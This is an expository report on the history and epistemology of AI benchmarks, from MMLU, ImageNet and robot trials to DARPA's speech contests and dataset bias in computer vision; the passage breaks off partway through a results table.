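# Why language model research came to rely on benchmarks, and how computer vision and robotics differ

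## How a language model, a vision system and a robot are tested

In artificial intelligence research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which many groups use to compare their systems. In MNIST, a simple example, a program identifies handwritten digits in small grey images, and its score is the share it gets right. A leaderboard publicly ranks systems by their benchmark scores or, in a newer kind, by people's votes. MNIST still has one. Researchers call the best score reported so far the state of the art, or SOTA. Current methods reach about 99.87% on MNIST, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), and the field regards the problem as more or less solved.

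The word comes from land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove that served as a reference point for heights. Its present use reaches well beyond laboratories. Companies quote benchmark scores when they release and market a model. The European Union's AI Act also leans on benchmarks in several provisions, including those for deciding which general-purpose models carry systemic risk, as Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) of the European Commission's research centre point out in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*

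Most news of progress in large language models, the programs behind chatbots, comes as benchmark scores and leaderboard places. This report is about why that happened and how computer vision (programs that interpret images) and robotics differ. The assumed contrast between the fields may be partly wrong, so it helps to look first at one test from each.

### A multiple-choice question

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the MMLU test. Graduate and undergraduate students collected its 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, such as practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, and 14,079 of them are in the test set.

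In one sample question, which uses invented units, four daps equal seven yaps, five yaps equal three baps, and the model must find how many daps equal 42 baps. The options are (A) 28, (B) 21, (C) 40 and (D) 30. The testers' program puts a line naming the subject and up to five solved questions before the question, and the word "Answer" and a colon after it. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so the program can compare the probabilities of the four letters and take the highest as the model's answer. The model doesn't need to write out any reasoning. The correct answer is C, because 42 baps equal 70 yaps, which equal 40 daps, and the model gets the point only if it chose C. Scoring requires no human judgment because the correct answers are already in the answer key. Random guessing earns 25%. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time,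 scored 43.9%.

Another laboratory can repeat this test almost exactly. Hendrycks and colleagues put the questions and the code online, so the laboratory only needs access to the same model, which for GPT-3 meant using OpenAI's own service. But the score also depends on the text around each question. The same GPT-3 model's score fell to about 37.7% on the same questions when the testers left out the solved examples. Two laboratories that both report an "MMLU score" may therefore have run somewhat different tests.

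Putting the questions online risks contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. For example, a web scrape used for training may include an MMLU question. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists other routes, including blog posts and teaching materials that reproduce a question, and developers who deliberately train on test items to raise their leaderboard rank. To measure exposure, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, searched large collections of web text for the contents of 24 benchmarks. They cut each test entry into overlapping strings of 50 characters and called the entry "dirty" if at least 80% of the strings turned up. Twelve of the benchmarks had more than trivial contamination, and the rate for SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, was as high as 40%. These results show what test material was available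 for models to learn from, but they do not establish that any particular model learned the answers, or how far its score would drop without them.

### A labelled photograph

The best-known test for image classifiers was the ImageNet challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2010. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, describe how they gathered photographs from Flickr and search engines and had online workers label them. Each photograph had one correct label out of 1,000 categories. Competitors trained their programs on about 1.3 million labelled images, then ran them on 100,000 unlabelled test images and sent the predictions to the organisers' server for marking. The test images were a held-out test set, meaning examples kept out of training and used only for scoring.

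The reason for holding examples out is statistical. Write $f$ for the classifier, $x_i$ for a test photograph, $y_i$ for its correct label, and $\ell$ for the penalty, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The score is the average penalty over the $n$ test photographs:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Researchers want to know $R(f)$, the average penalty over all the photographs that the same collection method could have produced. Freiesleben and Zezulka set out conditions under which the score is a good estimate of it: the test photographs played no part in building the classifier, they are independent draws from a single source, and there are enough of them. Contamination violates the first condition, because the classifier is then not independent of the test photographs. Even when every condition holds, the estimate applies only to photographs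 collected in the same way.

Marking is automatic. A classifier submits five guesses per photograph and is marked right if the official label is among them. Its top-5 error is the share of photographs it gets wrong. The organisers had a good reason for allowing five guesses, since perhaps a fifth of ImageNet photographs could reasonably carry more than one label, but the rule still produces odd results. Freiesleben and Zezulka imagine a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer". A program that answers miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan gets full marks, while one that answers standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, Irish terrier, mailbox and street sign gets none, even if the dog is sitting in a street.

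A vision test is easy to repeat exactly, perhaps easier than a language test. The image files stay the same, so any laboratory with the same classifier and labels will compute the same error. The one obstacle is that the test labels are secret, and competitors need the organisers' server to score against them. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), a well-known entry, used a separate set of 50,000 validation images for most of its experiments and sent only some to the server. Validation images are more convenient, but a team that repeatedly uses them to choose designs can no longer treat its validation score as a result on unseen examples.

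### A cup and a drawer

A robot policy is the program that turns a robot's camera images and instructions into movements. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested a policy of the same name on wheeled robots with two arms. In one task, the robot has to move an object, such as a cup, from a countertop into a drawer underneath. It earns one point each for picking up the object, opening the drawer, putting the object in, and closing the drawer with the object inside. A trial is one attempt, from a set starting position to success, failure or timeout, and the team normally ran ten trials per task for each policy.

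To make the comparison fair, the testers gave every policy the same objects and alternated between policies, so that a change in the room would affect all of them about equally. They discarded trials that broke off because a robot failed or time ran out. However, the people who built the candidate policy also chose the tasks, wrote the scoring scheme and ran the trials. By contrast, Hendrycks and colleagues tested other people's models, and the ImageNet organisers accepted entries from anyone.

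Robot testers also have to decide what counts as success. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe how three of them watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink. The robot poured the ice, hesitated over the table with the cup, then put the cup down and tipped it over. Two of the three called the trial a failure and one called it a success. A points scheme like the one for the drawer removes much of this disagreement, provided someone writes it before the trials begin.

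Kress-Gazit and colleagues say that exact repetition is impossible with a physical system. Light, camera angle and the placement of objects all shift a little, and learned policies are very sensitive to these changes. One of their shirt-folding policies succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After the laboratory was reorganised, they ran it again from the same starting positions and it failed all 8 trials. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the drop, since a policy with a steady success rate of 65% would fail every trial in only about two of ten thousand sets of eight. A team in another laboratory would therefore have little hope of reproducing the original result.

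### Is the contrast real?

There are two problems with the explanation these tests suggest, which is that language models are tested with exams because exams suit them, and robots with demonstrations because nothing else works.

Computer vision has also relied heavily on leaderboards, so the practice can't be unique to language research. ImageNet is easy to share for the same reasons as MMLU, and vision researchers were competing over its rankings a decade before MMLU appeared. The winning error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) recounts that the classification contest ended that year.

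Robotics is also less of an exception than the drawer test suggests, because much robot testing happens in simulation. A simulator can restore exactly the same starting position every time, though it is an imperfect copy of the world. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) covers robot policies built on models trained on images and text, and it names LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, as the benchmark that papers on such policies report most. *Beyond Which* (2026), which proposes a new method, compares rival policies in a table just like those in language model papers. OpenVLA, from 2024, has an average success rate of 76.5%, and ACoT-VLA, from 2026, has 98.5%, the second-best average in the table. LIBERO uses the same tasks, objects and style of instruction for training and testing, as *APT* (2026) notes, so a high score is no evidence that a policy can handle a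 task it has not practised. Real robots now have a public ranking too, which Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, built from evaluators' choices between pairs of unnamed policies.

Language modeling, computer vision and robotics all have leaderboards. Any difference between the fields is in how much weight people put on leaderboards and what other evidence they expect.

They also share the problem of saturation, in which leading systems score so near the maximum that a benchmark no longer separates them. This has happened to MNIST, and LIBERO seems to be heading the same way. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) proposes an index of saturation and applies it to 60 language benchmarks. The index is $\exp(-R^2)$, where $R$ is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. It is close to 1 when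 the gap is too small to distinguish the leading systems. By this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, with values of 0.7 or more.

That count depends heavily on how the formula treats the number of questions in a benchmark. To stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of $n$ questions as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth 88% on a test of 10,000 questions. Their formula then gives about 0.8, which is high saturation, but using all 10,000 questions would give almost zero. When they reran the analysis with the full count, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, though the order from most to least saturated barely changed. The order therefore deserves more trust than the figure of "nearly half".

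### What a score is for

Even if the score is accurate and the benchmark still separates the leading systems, researchers have to ask what the score is evidence of. That question involves two kinds of validity.

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) explains it with GSM8K, a benchmark meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. GSM8K uses school word problems and gives a mark when the final answer matches exactly. Any of these choices can make a test less valid. For example, AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can handle large numbers. Of the 445 language model benchmarks the paper reviewed, fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

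External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions of the test. For example, Black and colleagues ran the drawer task in mock rooms and in three real homes, and found that performance in the mock rooms was representative of performance in the homes. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because there were only ten trials per task.

Robot tests and language model benchmarks have nearly opposite weaknesses. Putting a cup in a drawer is close to what a buyer would want a robot to do, so the test's construct validity is hardly in doubt. The concern is whether the result would hold in another kitchen. MMLU questions are the same in every laboratory, but it is much less clear what a multiple-choice answer measures.

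How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test, and people often confuse three purposes: comparing methods, showing that a product works, and measuring general capability.

Comparing methods is the least demanding use of a test. To find out whether a new design beats an old one, a researcher has to test both under the same conditions, but the scores can mean little in absolute terms. Partial results are useful too. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a pancake-making policy that flipped the pancake in all 23 trials but finished the whole job, with the pancake on the plate, in only 4. That result is somewhat encouraging for the policy's developers, because most of the failures came at one step, lifting the pancake after the flip.

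For someone who wants a pancake, the robot fails four times out of five. Showing that a product works, as opposed to ranking it against others, requires an absolute success rate under the buyer's conditions and some account of how the product fails, and first place on a leaderboard provides neither. Black and colleagues kept the two purposes separate, comparing policies in mock rooms and running the final evaluation in real homes.

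Measuring general capability, an ability presumed to be shared across many tasks, is the most ambitious of the three. Nobody can observe this ability directly, so *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats it as a construct, something researchers must infer from several imperfect indicators. Benchmarks that measure the same ability should rank models similarly and agree with one another more than with benchmarks that measure something else. Freiesleben and Zezulka see some irony in using benchmarks this way. The US defence research agency DARPA took up shared tests in the 1980s partly to get away from grand claims about general intelligence, and language model researchers now make such claims again on the strength of benchmark scores. GPT-3's 43.9% on MMLU shows the difficulty, because it averages subject scores that ranged from 69% on US foreign policy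 to 26% on college chemistry, about what guessing would have achieved.

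## The historical record in speech and language research

DARPA's contests of the 1980s set the pattern for language benchmarks, but shared test data is older. In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky of Bell Labs built a scanner that turned handwriting into punch cards. They had 50 people write out the 26 capital letters and the ten digits, which gave them 1,800 characters, each stored as a 12 by 12 grid of black or white points. Several American laboratories were then working on programs to read handwriting, and each had tested its program only on its own samples.

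Highleyman and Kamentsky used their cards to check other people's results. Woody Bledsoe and a colleague had reported a method that read 78.4% of hand-printed characters correctly. Orr and Kang (2024) recount in *AI as a Sport* that the same method read only 19.6% of the new characters correctly.

The first figure could still be correct. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes how Bledsoe found the new result suspiciously low and asked for the cards. He trained his program on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other ten, which may have been the first time anyone split a dataset into training and test parts. He adjusted the program's settings until it got about 40% right, and blamed the remaining errors on the small number of examples. The handwriting was also hard to read, and people misread 15.7% of it in informal trials. The same method therefore had three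 quite different scores, depending on the characters and on who tuned the program. With shared cards, other groups could at least work on the same problem. One later reached 58.3%, and another 68.3%.

Highleyman offered copies to anyone who would pay for duplication and postage, and called the data an "incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard". Orr and Kang treat this as the moment when a research community formed around a benchmark. Its later influence is less clear. Hardt and Recht estimate that fewer than 20 copies may have existed, and say hardly anyone remembered the data by the late 1980s, when benchmarks became common. Highleyman had left the subject by 1963. According to remarks by Recht that gwern copied to a forum, Highleyman thought the project a failure because the computers of the time were too weak. The episode shows that researchers needed a common test,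 but there is little sign that DARPA got the idea from it.

### Pierce's attack and the lean years

The reliance on benchmarks can be traced back to John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive who had supervised the invention of the transistor. In 1966 he wrote a pessimistic report on machine translation for the US National Academies. In 1969 he published a much harsher letter about speech recognition, comparing its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamor," he wrote. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) says his criticism left little interest in funding computational linguistics between 1970 and 1986, apart from one more attempt at speech recognition in the early 1970s.

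The leading laboratories in the rest of AI fared better, with large DARPA grants that carried few conditions, beginning with $2.2 million for MIT in 1963. DARPA's programme managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work. According to an official history quoted by Koch and Peterson, they relied on "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" when grantees gave talks. The wider field lost its funding only when the market collapsed for expert systems, programs that reasoned from hand-written facts and rules.

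The date of that collapse affects the causal explanation. Hardt and Recht place the funding winter in the mid-1980s and present DARPA's new testing scheme as a way around it. Koch and Peterson place the winter in the late 1980s but date the proposal for the scheme to 1985. If their dates are right, the scheme began before the general collapse, in a field that had been short of money for about 15 years. Pierce's attack would then be a better explanation than the wider winter for why speech recognition came first.

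### How the common task worked

In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager who had a small budget and wanted to measure immediately what the agency's money had bought, proposed a competition. DARPA would set a task, and research groups would build systems to transcribe recordings that the builders had never heard. The group with the most accurate system would win the grant, and every group would have to share its methods. This became the Common Task Framework, and its critics called the contests "bake-offs".

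Charles Wayne, who had come to DARPA from the National Security Agency, organised the first contest in 1987. He enlisted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government body, to prepare shared data and act as a neutral examiner.

For speech, the score was at first the percentage of words that a system got right. Researchers later settled on the word error rate, which *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking*, a 2021 essay on natural language processing (NLP), defines as

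$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where $S$ is the number of words the system replaced with wrong ones, $D$ the number it left out, $I$ the number it added, and $N$ the number of words actually spoken. Take a sentence from TIMIT, an early speech dataset for which 630 people read ten sentences each: "She had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year." Suppose a program writes "soot" for "suit", adds "the" before "water" and leaves out "all". It got nine of the eleven words right, or 82%, and that figure takes no account of the extra word. The word error rate is 3/11, or 27%, and it corresponds to the three corrections a typist would have to make.

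Both measures wrongly treat every word as equally important. Mark Liberman, a linguist who used to work at Bell Labs, has defended such crude measures for research that will take decades, provided they point in roughly the right direction. But he thinks a finished product needs a measure that fits its use and reflects how serious its different errors are.

Two systems entered the 1987 contest. Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon University brought one that worked from rules. The company BBN Technologies brought a hidden Markov model, a statistical program that treats speech as a chain of unobserved states, roughly the successive sounds of a word, each of which produces certain acoustic measurements with certain probabilities. Its builders estimate those probabilities from recordings. In the standard formulation, the program takes a new recording $A$ and looks for the word sequence $W$ that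 maximises

$$P(A \mid W)\,P(W)$$

The first factor is the probability of the recording if someone spoke those words, and the second is the probability of the words themselves. Researchers call the second factor a language model, and the name has carried over to today's much larger programs.

BBN's system won narrowly in 1987. Five more teams took part in 1988, and the statistical approach won decisively. Koch and Peterson see this as the point when benchmarking proved its scientific worth, because comparing systems on one crude number settled a dispute that researchers had argued over for years.

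The second result is much better evidence than the first. A contest between two systems compares two teams as well as two ideas, and a narrow win could easily be luck. Hidden Markov models also dated from the 1960s, so the idea alone doesn't explain why the statistical approach won when it did. John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's entries, told Koch and Peterson that linguists used to dismiss the models as "dumb engineering", largely because computers had been too slow and data too scarce to train them. Better hardware had made the statistical approach's success possible, and the contests revealed it.

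### Why funders and researchers accepted it

Under the scheme, funders no longer had to rely only on the researchers' own accounts. The language researcher Ken Church, whom Hardt and Recht quote, later called Wayne's programme "glamour-and-deceit-proof", clearly a reply to Pierce. Church adds that the contests produced charts of steady progress, which helped sell the programme to possible sponsors. Some agencies remained unconvinced, and Orr and Kang quote one objection that borrowed Pierce's image: "You can not turn water into gasoline, no matter what you measure."

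Researchers didn't like it much either. One complained that it was like being back in first grade. Koch and Peterson think they went along because money was scarce, and this is surely a large part of the explanation. But some laboratories joined the contests without any DARPA funding, so the tests must have offered them something besides grants. Church recalls that researchers who had objected to being tested twice a year began to test themselves every hour, which suggests that they valued the quick feedback. With a fixed dataset and an automatic score, they could do what they called hill climbing, which meant making a small change and keeping it if the score improved.

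A 2011 talk abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) describes the same shift. DARPA began its common tasks as insurance against fraud, and they turned out to be a very effective way for researchers to communicate. According to the abstract, their most important effects may have been lowering the barriers to entering the field and speeding up the exchange of results.

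In their own account of DARPA's language programmes, as summarised in a magazine of the AAAI, the main American AI society, Wayne and Liberman attribute the later progress to the common tasks, but also to strong multiyear funding, larger datasets and rapidly increasing computing power. All of these arrived in the same programmes within a few years of one another, so the historical record can't separate the effect of the contests from the others.

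### From funded contests to open ones

In 1992 DARPA and NIST extended the method to written text with the Text Retrieval Conference, or TREC, a yearly series of workshops. Participants in a retrieval task worked with the same documents and the same questions, and human judges decided which documents were relevant to each question. A system might do well on one question and badly on another, so the organisers averaged its scores over many questions. The design came from tests at Cranfield in England in the 1960s, so search researchers had a testing tradition of their own, about two decades older than Sears's proposal.

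Another route to benchmarking began outside DARPA. In 1987, the year of Wayne's first contest, a doctoral student named David Aha began putting datasets on a public server at the University of California, Irvine. Aha wanted to compare his own algorithms with a rival family of methods, and thought it ridiculous that the field had no such service. The repository had no prize money or official examiner, but researchers adopted it quickly because it was easy to use and let them compare their results with earlier ones. By 1995 researchers were also complaining about it. At a conference that year, Lorenza Saitta attacked the repository for letting researchers publish dull papers about small variations on existing methods.

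The Irvine repository suggests that some form of benchmarking would have spread without DARPA, because shared data saved researchers so much work. DARPA added money, secret test data and an outside examiner, which a doctoral student could not have supplied.

Academic conferences gradually began hosting benchmark contests without DARPA or NIST, and companies began paying for them. The most famous company contest was the Netflix Prize. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD-by-post rental company, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own program. It released about 100 million ratings by 480,189 customers and kept three million aside for scoring. A public leaderboard showed each team's progress towards the 10% target, and Netflix kept a separate test set private so that teams could not tailor their programs to the leaderboard scores. About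 40,000 teams entered, including professors, students and hobbyists.

In June 2009 a team named BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos reached the Netflix Prize target with a combination of 104 algorithms. Netflix paid the prize but never deployed the winning system. Its engineers explained that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the work of running such a complicated system. The business had also changed since Netflix launched streaming in 2007. The company could now see what people watched, where they paused and whether they finished, so predicting star ratings was no longer the most useful thing to do.

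Orr and Kang build their larger argument on this case. They compare a benchmark to a basketball court, whose standard markings make a win in Toronto comparable to a win in New Orleans. In their account, Highleyman's data created a community, DARPA's contests gave it official standards, and the Netflix Prize made it a sport in which the goal was to top the leaderboard. The Netflix story supports the last step well, since participants reported refreshing the leaderboard through the final hours. The connections between the three episodes are weaker. Orr and Kang chose them as striking moments about 20 years apart and acknowledge that there were others, and the similarities between the episodes don't show that one led to the next.

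### From one task to many

Through most of this period, a language benchmark tested one skill, and researchers built a separate system for each skill. A program that translated sentences could not also answer questions about a passage, and researchers did not expect it to. Each benchmark usually came with its own training examples. Since every group could train on the same material, a difference in scores was reasonable evidence of a difference in methods.

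Koch and Peterson describe two developments at Google that changed this. In 2013 researchers there showed that neural networks could learn useful patterns from simple exercises such as predicting the next word in a text. These exercises don't require hand-labelled text, so the supply of training material became enormous. In 2017 another group introduced the transformer, a network design that can relate any word in a passage to any other. Developers could now train one large model on general text and adapt it to many tasks with a much smaller set of labelled examples for each.

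A test of one skill was a poor way to judge a model like that. GLUE, released in 2018, therefore combined several existing tasks, such as recognising paraphrases and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and averaged the results. The average let outsiders follow a whole field through a single number.

According to the NLP essay, programs needed more than 15 years to pass human performance on MNIST and on Switchboard, a test of telephone speech, but only about a year on GLUE. They soon did the same on SuperGLUE, a harder collection from 2019 for which the organisers invited proposals from other researchers. Models had improved quickly, but the tests also had faults. In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. The people who wrote the second sentences had fallen into habits of phrasing, so a model could often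 give the right answer without seeing the first sentence.

Researchers responded by making the tests broader. MMLU replaced specialised language tasks with exam questions in 2020, and BIG-bench collected many tasks from volunteers across the field. This seems a natural response to general models, but it changed what comparing two scores could show.

Freiesleben and Zezulka count a shared training set among the standard parts of a benchmark. MMLU has almost none. It provides only a few solved questions, and a model's developer may have trained it on anything. If one model beats another, the reason could be a better method, more text, more computing power or some combination, and readers can't tell which from the score. MMLU therefore lacks much of what made Sears's contests good for comparing methods.

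This also removed some of the protection against deceit. NIST prepared the tests for DARPA's contests, and the competitors had not seen the test recordings. MMLU's questions, however, are online, and a company can test its own model and publish the result, as Google did when it launched its Gemini models. Orr and Kang quote Pierce's line about suckers and glamour again because they think benchmark figures now help create the hype that shared tests once helped control.

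Researchers can also keep using a measure after the reasons for it no longer apply. The essay cites a review of machine translation papers from 2019 and 2020, 82% of which relied only on BLEU, a score based on the overlap between a program's wording and a human translation. Researchers had proposed 108 alternatives over the previous decade, and many of these agreed better with human judgments. BLEU was a reasonable guide when translations were bad, but it was much less useful for finding the best of several good systems.

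### Did benchmarking narrow the field?

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarking made AI research very fast and very narrow. In most sciences, they say, researchers judge work slowly, through peer review, citation and debate about theory, and weigh several qualities, such as accuracy, simplicity and explanatory power. They call this organic evaluation. Benchmarking is a formal evaluation that puts predictive accuracy above other qualities. If researchers need a state-of-the-art score to publish in a prestigious venue, their safest project is a small change to the method that already has the best score.

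Since about 2012, pursuing high benchmark scores has usually meant using deep learning (neural networks with many layers), because developers found that larger networks and larger datasets raised scores quite reliably. Researchers with a different approach had to match those scores before anyone would consider its other merits. Koch and Peterson call the outcome an "epistemic monoculture", after the farming practice of planting a single crop.

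The decline of the learning curve is a small example of what was lost. Early machine learning papers often included this graph of accuracy against the number of training examples. A method that learned from little data would look good on it even if its final accuracy was ordinary. Tables that list only accuracy have largely replaced these graphs, and they don't show that strength.

The evidence comes from archives, 45 interviews and a computational analysis of 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 in 14 leading venues. Koch and Peterson searched the papers' titles, abstracts and topic labels for keywords associated with five approaches, then used a statistical model to estimate how quickly new papers on each approach appeared and when that rate changed. The rate for neural networks began rising sharply in 2013, while the rates for the other approaches stayed roughly flat.

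Koch and Peterson say the rival approaches "effectively faded away", although the number of papers on them stayed constant. They argue that because the field was growing exponentially, a constant number of papers was a shrinking share. This supports the claim that the rivals received less of the field's attention, but it is weaker evidence that researchers abandoned them. The choice of venues may also exaggerate the change, because it leaves out the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, a traditional venue for work on Bayesian networks, one of the rival approaches.

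The larger difficulty is that, by Koch and Peterson's own account, benchmarks were already central in the 1990s and 2000s, when research was unusually varied. Decision trees, support vector machines and Bayesian methods each had a period of popularity. So benchmarking alone can't have produced a monoculture. Koch and Peterson accept this, and say that peer review and mathematical theory still had some influence in those years, and that no approach could pull far ahead with little data and slow computers. Research narrowed only after a neural network won the 2012 ImageNet contest by a wide margin.

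A later version of the paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, states the argument in a way that fits the dates better. It describes a symbiosis between benchmarks and large neural networks. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which the networks excelled, and the networks were so hard to interpret that researchers had difficulty judging them in other ways and came to depend more on benchmarks. This is plausible, but it makes benchmarking only part of the explanation, and it is reasonable to think that deep learning would have won under almost any system of evaluation because it worked so much better.

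Some of the interviews suggest that money from technology companies was a further cause. An anonymous principal scientist at Apple called adding data and computing power "the path of least resistance", because it guarantees some improvement while an intellectual breakthrough is unpredictable. By 2022 Google, Microsoft and Meta were spending at least $20 billion a year on AI research, against about $6 billion from the US government. Church told Koch and Peterson that "NIST no longer matters". A company that wants predictable returns has reason to prefer scaling whether or not conferences insist on benchmark scores.

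Researchers also argued publicly about the trade. At the NeurIPS conference in 2017, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht (Hardt's textbook co-author) used an award speech to compare deep learning to alchemy, since nobody could explain why it worked. Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI laboratory, replied angrily that rejecting a method that works better just because the theory is missing is like looking for lost car keys under a street light when you dropped them somewhere else. They disagreed about whether accuracy was enough, but both sides accepted that it had become the main standard.

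Other writers see much the same history as mostly a success. *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) attributes the recent speed of AI research to shared data, shared code and competitive challenges, which together let anyone reproduce and build on a result with almost no effort. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* accepts the ethical and political case against benchmarks, including the complaint that they favour large companies, but holds that they have undeniably driven progress. Koch and Peterson don't really dispute this success, but they say nobody can answer whether a monoculture is better or worse for knowledge than ordinary basic science.

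### Memories and documents as evidence

Much of this history rests on the recollections of participants. Koch and Peterson interviewed the DARPA and NIST staff who introduced formal testing and industry researchers who developed or promoted the statistical methods. These people are good witnesses to motives, such as why DARPA wanted numerical scores. They are less reliable on effects, because many built careers on the change and none saw what would have happened without it. Koch and Peterson balanced the sample somewhat by also interviewing critics of deep learning and academics who had trained in the older, rule-based groups.

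The published histories also share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Anecdotes that appear in several histories may come from only one or two people. Koch and Peterson include the remark about first grade, and so do Orr and Kang. Orr and Kang also tell the story of researchers who tested themselves every hour, as do Hardt and Recht, who took it from Church.

Documents from the time are better evidence of who did what and when. Orr and Kang credit Wayne with introducing the Common Task Framework, while Koch and Peterson trace the idea to Sears a year or two earlier. The proceedings of DARPA's February 1986 speech recognition workshop in Palo Alto include a paper by MIT researchers on designing a database of recorded speech. Work on shared data was therefore under way more than a year before the first contest, so the contests can't have been its only cause, although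 Sears's proposal may have encouraged it.

Neither kind of evidence can show what speech research would have looked like if DARPA had kept funding people it trusted, or had funded nobody. There was only one DARPA, and it changed its methods just as computers became fast enough for statistical systems to work. The closest thing to a control group is another field with the same computers and many of the same statistical ideas, but whose funders and laboratories made different choices.

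## The historical record in computer vision and robotics

Vision researchers, like language researchers, came to judge one another's work by scores on shared data, so computer vision is a weak comparison for language research. Robotics is a better one. DARPA also paid for contests in robotics, but it held them in deserts and on mock disaster sites.

### Vision before ImageNet

Computer vision had a commercial success before it had a well-known leaderboard. Yann LeCun joined Bell Labs in 1988 and trained a neural network to read handwritten digits, and by the mid-1990s banks were using the technology to read cheques. At one point it read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States, according to a book quoted in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. The same line of research produced MNIST, a dataset of 60,000 training images and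 10,000 test images. LeCun and colleagues assembled it from digits that NIST, which also evaluated systems in DARPA's speech contests, had collected from census workers and school pupils.

Banks needed a system that did little more than read digits correctly, so a digit test measured something useful. But the test was a poor guide to performance on other tasks. When LeCun and others tried neural networks on larger, more complicated pictures, the results were disappointing, and many researchers moved on to other methods.

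Tests with ordinary photographs followed. As a doctoral student at Caltech, Fei-Fei Li gathered about 9,000 pictures in 101 categories, a collection known as Caltech 101. It became a benchmark as other researchers trained their programs on the same pictures and compared results, much as had happened with other kinds of data on Aha's server. From 2005, the PASCAL Visual Object Classes challenge, or PASCAL VOC, made such comparisons a yearly event.

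PASCAL VOC covered 20 kinds of object, such as cars and aeroplanes. In its detection task, a program had to draw a box around each object. The organisers divided the area that the program's box $b$ shared with the official box $B$ by the total area the two boxes covered:

$$\text{IOU}(b,B) = \frac{\text{area}(b \cap B)}{\text{area}(b \cup B)}$$

A value of 0.5 or more counted as a hit. Russakovsky and colleagues, who adopted the measure for the ImageNet contest, found this threshold too strict for small objects and lowered it for them. If an object is 10 pixels square and the program draws a box 20 pixels square around it, the value is 100/400, or 0.25, which counts as a miss under the original threshold. Yet each edge is only about five pixels out, which is an average error for a human annotator.

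The PASCAL organisers also tried to stop competitors from fitting their programs to the test. At first they changed the images every year, and from 2008 they withheld the test set and limited how often a team could request a score. Torralba and Efros, in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, thought measures like these could greatly reduce the problem. They were more critical of the importance researchers attached to winning. In the 2010 contest, a significance test showed no reliable difference between the top eight programs.

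### Torralba and Efros on dataset bias

In 2011, a year before deep learning took over the field, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros wrote that it had become virtually impossible to publish a recognition paper at CVPR, a leading vision conference, without a quantitative evaluation. They welcomed this up to a point, because datasets had made recognition research look less like a black art. But they reported a worry that researchers were spending more time looking at accuracy curves than at pictures, and that a completely new approach would at first score lower than carefully tuned old ones. They suggested using benchmark scores as a sanity check for new methods rather than competing for first place.

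Their deeper objection was that the datasets did not represent the visual world. To show this, they trained a classifier to guess which of 12 datasets a photograph came from, using 1,000 images from each. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for random guessing. Some of the differences between datasets are harmless, since one may contain mostly streets and another mostly countryside. So they repeated the test with cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, and the classifier was right 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Caltech 101 had mostly side views of cars, and ImageNet had many racing cars.

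They then measured how much this affected performance. For each of six datasets, they trained a standard classifier to find pictures containing a car, using 500 pictures with cars and 2,000 without. They tested each classifier on all six datasets. The score was average precision, which is high when the classifier ranks the pictures with cars above the rest.

| Training dataset | Score on the same dataset | Average score on the other five |
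|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2% | 19.8% |
| LabelMe | 34.0% | 24.5% |
| PASCAL VOC | 35.2% | 32.6% |
| ImageNet | 57.4% | 34.4% |
| Caltech 101 | 96.9% | 26.7% |
| MSRC | 68.4% | 26.8% |
| Average | 53.4% | 27.5% |

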